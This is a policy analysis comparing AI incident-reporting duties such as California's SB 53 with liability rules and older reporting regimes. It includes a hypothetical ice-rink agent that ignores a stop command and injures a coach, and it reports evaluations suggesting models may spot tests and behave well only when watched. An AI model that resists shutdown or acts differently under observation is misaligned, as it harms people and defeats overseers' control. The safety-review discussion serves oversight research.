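Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, derives the same two problems formally. Regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Neither is necessarily better, and using both is generally best. But his model concerns rules that make companies take precautions, and requiring a report does not by itself make a company spend the $500 million.

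### Choosing who must report

A disclosure law needs a test for who it covers, and computing power was an attractive choice. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can see which companies are scaling up by tracking the computing resources they use, and can roughly predict how capable a model will be from the resources that went into it. The burden then falls on large companies, which can best bear it, and not on users. But by February 2025, Caputo also saw growing evidence that developers were starting to rely less on ever larger initial training runs.

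Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasize the same problem. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Models like these perform better when they reason for longer, but a threshold based on training doesn't count the computing power used for that reasoning.

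Even the computing power used in training is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved point, and a law has to specify whether either adds to the total. Counting becomes harder still if a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that poor accounting rules could encourage companies to game the threshold and discourage them from reducing risks. For instance, if computing power spent on making a model safer counts toward the total, a company just under the threshold has a reason to skip that safety work.

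Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mainly on the company rather than on its models. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models. Legislators without technical training can understand a spending threshold, and a high enough one exempts startups.

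A law that regulates companies could address some dangers that a rule about individual models would miss. For example, a thief could steal an algorithm that lets a rival build a dangerous model, or an employee could sabotage the systems that a developer uses to detect trouble. The law could also require a company to report at regular intervals on whatever models it has, which would avoid disputes over whether an updated model counts as new.

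The laws states have passed are a compromise between the two approaches, combining computing power with revenue. The proposed FRONTIER Act moves closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's position by counting spending on AI development.

Such thresholds single out a few firms, which is the usual complaint about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier and see this largely as an advantage, because the government has few people who understand the technology and should direct their attention to where the new risks first appear. Selecting companies by size also implies no judgment of their conduct. English law similarly requires laboratories to report disease because they are the ones that find it.

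The complaint has more force if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. A small company could then pose a risk similar to that of a large one while having to disclose much less to the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own. They are less worried that a large developer would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few companies involved, such a split would be easy to spot.

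The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal body develop a changing definition based on what models can do. This would track the danger more closely than spending or computing power does. But if a company comes under the law only when somebody finds a dangerous ability in its model, the company has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", particularly while the public depends on developers to investigate their own models.

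### Could mandatory disclosure discourage testing?

A similar problem can arise even when coverage depends only on size. If a company must publish whatever it learns about a product's dangers, it may prefer to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this effect. Each company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is, and buyers then decide whether to purchase.

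Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns $16 million if buyers know it is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they know that nobody has tested it. If the maker must disclose any test result, it earns an average of $10 million by testing. That is $1 million more than it would earn without a test, so it will not pay more than $1 million for one.

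When disclosure is voluntary, a maker can hide a bad result. Buyers distrust a silent maker, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never tested. Suppose a silent maker therefore earns $6.25 million. A maker that tests now earns $16 million if the result is good and $6.25 million if it is bad, an average of about $11.1 million. A maker that doesn't test earns $6.25 million, so a test is worth up to about $4.9 million, nearly five times as much as before.

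More companies will test their products if they are free to hide the results. Buyers lose because they never learn of the bad results, but they gain because more companies discover and announce that their products are safe. Polinsky and Shavell show that either effect can be larger, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better if what companies know is fixed, but it may be worse if they can choose how much to learn.

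Negligence liability does not change the result in the model, because companies take the care that the law requires, never have to pay, and so face the same incentives as before. Under strict liability, buyers know that the company will compensate them for any harm, so they have no reason to care about test results and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This holds only if the company can compensate them in full, which a developer with $10 billion in assets could not do after a $100 billion disaster.

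The model fits frontier AI only roughly. In it, companies hide bad results because buyers would go elsewhere, whereas many of the harms that worry AI lawmakers would fall on people who bought nothing. A developer might therefore lose few sales over a worrying test result. But the result might bring an investigation or delay a release, which a developer could want to avoid just as much. Developers also have to test their AI systems to find out whether they work, so the tests most at risk of being dropped are probably those whose only purpose is to look for danger.

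Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that requiring tests as well as disclosure would remove the problem if the government could perfectly regulate what companies find out. In practice, they note, American rules require makers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for longer or for toxic smoke. A company that wanted to avoid bad news could pass the required tests and do no others.

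The EU's AI Act directly requires evaluations. The American state laws instead hold a large developer to its own framework. The developer could not quietly drop a test that the framework promises, but it could choose an undemanding test from the start, or revise the framework to remove the test and give its reasons.

A good test is also harder to define for an AI model than for a bicycle brake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behavior, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. A legislature that fixed a list of required tests today would probably get some of them wrong. This is a fair reason to let developers choose their own tests for now, provided that outsiders can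 see and criticize their choices.

### How much a company's own report can establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed account by a developer of the dangers of its own models. In the section on misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognize that they are being tested more often than it believes, which would make their good behavior in those tests less reassuring.

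In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

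The review of Anthropic's report shows that a company's own report can give outsiders an argument to examine, and that the company can reach the right conclusion for reasons those outsiders find unconvincing. The reviewers read an internal version that included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which a member of the public could not have discovered.

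Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the company's reasoning but had little means of finding facts that it had left out of both versions of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say its comments did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next piece of work, on the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter for a law like SB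 53, which relies on companies to apply their own frameworks in good faith, because a company can be sincere and still misjudge whether its models have crossed a threshold it set.

The public did not see more of the evidence, even though METR had better access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and disclose the existence of the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgment on much of the rest.

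Anthropic's reason is respectable, and it suggests why a law might combine public disclosure with confidential reports to the state. A government office could read what a developer reasonably withholds from its competitors. The office would also need staff able to judge that information, and New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September.

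## How does a duty to report differ from liability?

A duty to report requires a company to give the government information, but not to compensate anyone who was injured. A company that behaved recklessly can fully comply by filing a truthful report on time. Under liability, the company must compensate the injured person, but usually only after that person has sued and proved a case. The table compares SB 53's duties to publish and report with the two main forms of liability for accidents in American law.

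| | Duties to publish and report (SB 53) | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Company's size, a date, a model release or a listed incident | Injury or damage | Injury or damage |
| **Harm** | Not needed, except for most listed incidents | Needed | Needed |
| **Causation** | Needed only where the definition of an incident includes harm | Needed | Needed |
| **Standard of conduct** | None, beyond filing truthfully and on time | Reasonable care | None |
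| **Who enforces it** | Attorney General | Injured person | Injured person |
| **Result** | Information, or a penalty paid to the state if it is missing | Compensation | Compensation |
| **When it acts** | Before any harm, or within days of it | After the harm, often by years | After the harm, often by years |

Duties to report frameworks, release reports and summaries of internal risk require neither harm nor causation, but duties to report most listed incidents require one or both. A developer that loses control of a model therefore has to consider whether this caused an injury before it knows whether to file. The developer makes that judgment itself, and no court has to agree before the duty applies.

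Strict liability resembles a reporting duty in that neither depends on how careful the company was. But a strictly liable company owes damages only if it has harmed someone, while a large developer must publish a framework regardless. The threat of a lawsuit, whether or not the claim requires proof of fault, can also make a company careful well before any accident, which is the effect Shavell studied.

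### One incident under four rules

Suppose a large developer tests a frontier model's stop command 20,000 times without a failure before releasing the model. It then runs the model as an agent that manages the refrigeration at an ice rink. The agent keeps adjusting the valves after the developer's engineers order it to stop. Ammonia leaks into the building, and a skating coach spends a week in hospital with damaged lungs. Treatment and lost wages come to $300,000. On March 2, the developer finds in its logs that the agent ignored the command.

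**The reporting duty.** Nobody has to prove anything at this stage. The developer compares the facts it has with SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The facts meet it because the developer lost control of a frontier model and somebody was injured as a result, so it must report to the Office of Emergency Services by March 17. The 20,000 tests don't affect this duty. The coach gets nothing from the report and may never learn of it, because it is confidential.

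To win a negligence claim, the coach must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury and the losses. Each point must be more likely than not. The test record is good evidence of care, so the coach would probably need evidence to counter it, such as a message from an engineer who saw the agent ignore the command in an internal trial. The coach would also have to show that fixing the flaw would have prevented the leak. If the claim succeeded, the coach would receive $300,000 and perhaps compensation for pain, possibly several years later.

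**Strict liability.** American courts have not settled whether or when strict liability applies to an AI model, so this example assumes that a legislature has imposed it. The draft SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, seems to come close. It would hold developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under such a rule, the coach must prove that the agent's actions released the ammonia and that the ammonia caused the lung damage. The developer could not use its tests as a defense, but it could still win by showing that a corroded valve would have failed that evening anyway.

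Suppose the developer files nothing until April. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty for failing to report on time, which goes to the state. The Attorney General would have to prove that the developer was large enough for the penalty to apply, that a critical safety incident occurred, and that the developer discovered it on March 2 and missed the deadline. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the developer was careless in running the agent or in filing late.

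In the last case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the loss of control hurt the coach, because the definition of the incident includes an injury. That is most of what the coach would have to prove under strict liability, and the developer could call the same expert witness about the corroded valve. A penalty for failing to report is therefore hardest to collect when the cause is in dispute, which is also when a prompt report would have been especially useful.

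If the coach had gone home early and the building had been empty, the rink's owner might sue over the cost of repairs, but nobody would have a claim for personal injury under either kind of liability. SB 53 would also not require a report of the loss of control, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, combined reporting with a requirement much closer to liability. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to prevent it from "causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

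"Reasonable care" is a term from negligence law. The bill also tied its largest penalties to harm. The Attorney General could have collected them for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", damages or steals property, or poses an imminent threat to public safety. The duty of care would have applied before anyone was hurt, but the penalties would mostly have followed an injury. Unlike ordinary negligence law, the bill gave injured people no new right to sue over a breach of that duty.

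| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| **Release of a model** | Banned if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such requirement |
| **Independent audit** | Every year | None |
| **Safety plan** | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework (large developers) |
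| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model trained with $200 million worth of computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

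SB 53 keeps the parts of SB 1047 that produce information and drops most of those used to judge conduct. In the ice rink example, the Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to argue that 20,000 tests of a stop command were too few, unless the developer committed to more in its own framework.

California also weakened the reporting duty when it moved from liability to disclosure, though it could have dropped the duty of care and kept SB 1047's broader definition of a reportable incident. That definition covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including some in which a model acted without a user's request, and it did not require an injury. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had a fair chance of qualifying.

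### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, three senators discussed setting a standard of conduct in federal law: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. The effort gained urgency after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft that the public had not seen.

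*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the proposal would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. A few days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the Commerce Secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

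This is a fault standard, because a company that took unreasonable risks would violate it even if nobody was hurt. Unlike in an ordinary negligence case, the government could act before anyone was hurt, and the company would have to show that it had been careful, rather than the injured person having to prove that it was careless.

Much would have depended on what "reasonable" meant, which Rozen could not determine. If it meant following common industry practice, a developer would have faced little risk of liability as long as it was no less careful than its rivals. If it meant weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected harm, a developer might have had to spend $500 million to avoid $800 million in expected losses, as in the earlier example, even if no rival did so. A reporting duty avoids this argument because it doesn't require the government to decide how much safety is enough.

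President Trump said on September 14 that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. The same day, Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text had been published and that Cruz had cancelled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz told them that the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress in January.

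Others have since proposed their own plans. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. They did not count the bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

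### Stopping a model without blaming its developer

A government can also restrict what someone does to prevent danger, without finding past harm or fault. For example, a health officer can isolate a patient with an infectious disease because the patient might infect others, even though the patient may have done nothing wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power over AI. Under the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The definition is rather loose because it does not specify how likely or how soon the catastrophe must be.

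The bill makes up for some of this with a detailed procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of danger and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
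3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect, with a written finding and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time, and must lift it if the danger has passed.

A developer could therefore face restrictions for about 135 days before the first renewal. Until a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

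The Secretary would not have to show at any stage that the developer had been careless. If a university researcher found a way to make a model give step-by-step help with a biological weapon, the Secretary could order the developer to withdraw the model, even if the developer's testing was the best in the industry. The developer's own incident report might supply the evidence for such an order.

Such an order could cost a blameless company far more than a penalty for misconduct. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.2 billion in sales during a 45-day suspension, while the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The potential loss is a good reason for the hearing, the deadlines and the burden of proof, none of which are needed for a simple duty to file a report.

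The bill does provide for judgments about conduct, but it separates them from the emergency power. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The organization would assess whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which resembles the balancing courts do in negligence cases. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

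The bill would fine these developers for denying the verifier access or failing to respond to its report, but not simply for having inadequate precautions. Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the revised act as containing "no binding federal safety standards". Disobeying an emergency order would be far more serious, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation for each day and up to 10 years in prison for a person who broke the order willfully. The prison sentence would depend on fault, but the order itself could be issued without a finding of fault.

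The U.S. House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the original, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 does not fit neatly into this scheme because it penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A critic could argue that this is in effect liability for bad conduct, since the state collects the penalty by proving that the company fell below a standard.

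The critic is right about this provision. A court that penalizes a developer for skipping a promised safety test has judged the developer's conduct, even if the developer published everything it had to. If fault means conduct below a legal standard, this is a finding of fault, because SB 53 gives the framework legal force. SB 53 is more accurately described as a disclosure law that also makes developers' promises in their frameworks enforceable.

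But the developer chooses what to promise, which makes the rule very different from negligence. Suppose one developer promises to run five safety tests before each release and runs four, while another promises one and runs it. Only the first has violated SB 53, although it ran four times as many tests. In a negligence case, a court would compare both with what a reasonable developer would have done, and the second would probably fall further short. Federal regulators treat privacy policies much as SB 53 treats these promises. A company that breaks a promise in its published policy may be guilty of deception, even if it was free not to make the promise.

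Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how faithfully the developer followed its safety protocol, how good the protocol was, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A developer therefore could not have protected itself by promising very little, as it largely can under SB 53 if its framework addresses the topics that the act lists.

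The wording of a framework also affects how close the penalty comes to negligence. If a developer promises to publish a risk tier for every new model, as the Midas Project says OpenAI did, a court only has to check whether it published one. But if it promises "appropriate safeguards", the court has to decide what was appropriate, which seems no different from deciding what was reasonable. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to make a few precise promises. Such promises would be easier for the public to check, but might leave out some of the precautions that matter most.

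The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have moved further toward a government standard. It required large developers to "comply with" their frameworks and directed the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents. If those requirements only listed topics to cover, developers would still have written their own rules, much as in California. If the requirements specified which tests to run and what results should stop a release, a developer that broke its framework would also have broken the government's rules.

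## Which older laws require reports without treating them as admissions?

American rules on drugs, medical devices and consumer products let a company file a report and still deny that its product caused harm. Air accident law keeps the official investigators' conclusions out of damages suits, and a 2022 law on cyberattacks keeps the victim's report out of court altogether. SB 53 gives developers none of these protections. Similar laws, such as those on data breaches and toxic emissions, also lack them.

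### Drugs, devices and consumer products

The current federal rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires a drug's maker to report any adverse event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdoses and cases where the drug failed to work. For example, a patient might suffer liver failure two weeks after starting a new blood pressure drug. The maker must report it even if the patient also drinks heavily and takes another medicine, so nobody knows what caused it.

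The company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Death, hospitalization and lasting disability all count as serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual. Causation matters mainly in studies done after approval, where the 15-day duty applies only if the company concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused the event.

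The trigger for medical devices is slightly narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, a phrase whose definition expressly includes user error. If a nurse sets an infusion pump to ten times the right dose and the patient dies, the manufacturer must report the death, even though the pump delivered the dose it was set to deliver. The manufacturer need not report if a doctor, nurse, engineer or similar expert reasonably concludes that the device played no part, but it must keep the reasoning on file.

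A device maker must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is usually 30 calendar days, but it is five working days when the company needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. SB 53 has no similar rule for malfunctions. Such a rule would almost certainly have covered the ammonia leak at the ice rink even if the building had been empty.

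The rule on consumer products comes closest to requiring a judgment about fault. The U.S. Code requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports any of several conclusions, including that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or that it creates an "unreasonable risk" of serious injury or death. Under the Commission's guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a firm deciding whether a risk is unreasonable should consider how useful the product is, how severe and likely the injury is, and whether a safer design is feasible. A court would weigh much the same factors in a negligence case.

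But the firm is judging whether its product is defective, which doesn't depend on how careful the firm was. The Commission gives the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material, which is defective if it can reach a power line, even if it was made exactly as designed. A kitchen knife is not defective merely because it is sharp, since it has to be sharp to be useful.

A firm's conduct has more bearing on when it must report. The Commission treats a firm as knowing what it would have learned by investigating complaints with "due care", so a company that leaves customers' letters unopened can't claim that it never discovered the problem. A firm normally has no more than ten working days to investigate, and must report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports one of the listed conclusions. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, and the act does not specify whether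 that includes what the developer should have discovered.

#### What a company may deny

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a non-admission clause in its drug rule because it saw that companies might withhold reports for fear of prosecution or lawsuits, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013). The clause lets a company deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the reported event. It also covers the FDA's release of the report, so publication doesn't count as an official finding against the drug.

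The clause for consumer products differs slightly by letting a firm deny that the information it submits "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product is defective or dangerous. That condition triggers the duty to report, so the firm can file a report while maintaining that it was not required to. This suits the Commission, which urges firms to report when in doubt. A similar clause might help a developer who is unsure whether an incident meets SB 53's definition, because the act requires the developer to explain why the incident qualifies.

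Although the regulation already includes a disclaimer, many device makers print their own on the form, and some add that the rules require them to report before they have complete information, according to MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation*. Nothing obvious prevents an AI developer from doing the same in its California reports, but a company's own disclaimer carries less weight than one written by Congress or a regulator.

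#### Who gets more than a disclaimer

When a patient dies after a pump fails, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The U.S. Code bars the use of the hospital's report in a civil suit between private parties, unless whoever made it knew it was false. The same protection covers voluntary reports by hospital employees and doctors, but not the manufacturer's own report of the same death.

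A plaintiff may want to use a report to prove that a device caused an injury or that the company already knew of the danger. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting* explains that this worries both hospitals and manufacturers, because early reports are often incomplete, speculative or wrong, and a jury may take them as fact. Congress gave hospitals firmer protection than manufacturers. Hospitals usually have no product to defend, and their reports help the FDA check what manufacturers tell it. An AI developer reporting on its own model is in the manufacturer's position, so it could not cite the hospitals' protection as a reason to give its own reports the same protection.

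The protection for product reports is narrower still. If a firm reports that its product breaks certain safety rules, prosecutors can't base a criminal case under the hazardous substances law on that report, except for offenses involving intent to defraud or mislead. This protection doesn't cover civil suits. Under the U.S. Code's *Private remedies* (2022), following the Commission's rules doesn't relieve a company of ordinary liability. SB 53 similarly leaves existing claims unchanged.

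The three regimes also differ in what the public learns. The FDA can publish device reports after removing trade secrets and personal information, and it withholds the names of patients, doctors and hospitals in drug reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission usually withholds a report until its staff have made a preliminary judgment about the hazard. After that, the firm can no longer keep its name, the product or the alleged defect confidential, even if the staff saw no substantial hazard.

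If a drug company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug and so stop its sale. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far smaller, and California has no approval to withdraw.

### Investigating air accidents without assigning blame

Air accident law separates reporting an event from investigating it. Under the federal rules in eCFR, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of any accident. It must do the same for listed serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if the aircraft lands safely. The operator must also file a written report within ten days of an accident, according to eCFR's *Reports and statements to be filed*. Investigators then take over and treat the operator as one of several sources of evidence.

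The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. The annex then states, "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022).

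ICAO developed this principle over decades. The list of amendments in its *Annex 13* shows that ICAO adopted the first edition in 1951, added a provision on the objective of investigations in 1975, and in 1994 called for separating investigations from proceedings to apportion blame. It strengthened that separation in 2010. The edition in force since November 2024, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), still has chapter headings on the objective and independence of investigations. A country can depart from these standards, but it must tell ICAO if it does.

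The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and others take part, including the country where the aircraft was made. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that a country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the scene and receive the final report. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and the final report should be public within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flow chart by the pilots' federation IFALPA. Outsiders therefore learn far more about a plane crash than they are likely to learn about an AI incident from California's annual summary.

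Investigators can find that somebody made a mistake without assigning blame. The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident, which may be that a pilot skipped a checklist or a mechanic fitted the wrong bolt. A jury would probably find such a conclusion very persuasive, so the U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident.

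The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) applies the ban to the Board's accident report, which contains the Board's conclusions, but not to the investigator's factual report. A dead passenger's family could use the factual report to show that a bolt had cracked, but would need its own expert to persuade the jury that the crack caused the crash. The ban also doesn't mention the written report that the operator files. It mainly protects investigators from becoming unpaid witnesses for one side, and protects the airline only as a result.

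Cockpit recordings get separate treatment. A court can release a recording to a party only after reviewing it in private and deciding that the party could not otherwise get a fair trial. It must then restrict the recording to that case. Transcripts of what an AI agent did are an obvious counterpart, and the state AI laws say nothing similar about them. (Crews and air traffic controllers can also report safety problems through a separate confidential system.)

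### Cyberattacks and data breaches

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives reports more protection than the laws on drugs, products or aircraft do. It will require organizations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report a substantial cyber incident to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report paying a ransom.

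The act protects the organization that reports in several ways:

- Nobody can use the report as evidence in court or before a regulator, or obtain it through pretrial discovery. The same goes for drafts and other documents created solely to prepare it.
- Federal, state and local governments can't regulate or punish the organization using information they obtained only from its report. There is an exception where a regulator accepts the report as a way to meet its own reporting rules.
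- Nobody can sue an organization for having submitted a report.
- The report is exempt from public records laws.

A company can't hide its ordinary records by describing them in a report. If a server log shows that it ignored a security warning, a plaintiff can still ask for the log. The protection also depends on cooperation. CISA can demand information from an organization that fails to report. If it has to issue a subpoena, it can pass the response to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it. This gives companies a good reason to disclose embarrassing information promptly.

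CIRCIA's reporting duties do not begin until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026. CIRCIA is a useful model for drafting a law, but by then there were no mandatory reports to show whether its protections work.

Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes the filing, which must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The form has no provision that a filing is not an admission and no general limit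 on how the filing can be used, and investors can sue if it is misleading. A limited safe harbor protects a company from one kind of fraud claim if it fails to file on time, but not if the filing is false.

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization that controls personal data must notify its national regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. A late notification must explain the delay, and the organization can supply details in stages. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organizations to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches.

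The GDPR has no non-admission clause either. It requires regulators to consider, when they set a fine, whether the organization reported the violation itself. This rewards reporting but still lets regulators use the report against the organization. Germany's data protection act goes further and bars authorities from using a notification in proceedings to fine the person who made it, unless that person consents.

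The organization that reports under these cyber regimes is usually the victim, even if it was careless, which makes generous protection easier to defend. A hospital that reports a ransomware attack is asking for help against a criminal. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents were the intruders, so a rule modeled on CIRCIA would have put the duty to report on Hugging Face. Giving OpenAI the same protection might still be sensible, but for a different reason, such as getting the information sooner.

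### Publishing lawful pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory requires factories and other facilities in certain industries to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and land, even if no incident occurred. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The duty applies to facilities with at least ten full-time employees that exceed a yearly threshold for a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds if the facility makes or processes the chemical, or 10,000 pounds if it uses it in other ways. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each facility.

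Most of these releases are legal, and many have a permit. The inventory sets no limit on emissions, so a facility does not break any rule by reporting a large number. The inventory needs no non-admission clause because a facility that reports admits only the quantity it released. It is therefore the best precedent for the duty to publish frontier AI frameworks and model reports, which also applies to companies that have had no accident.

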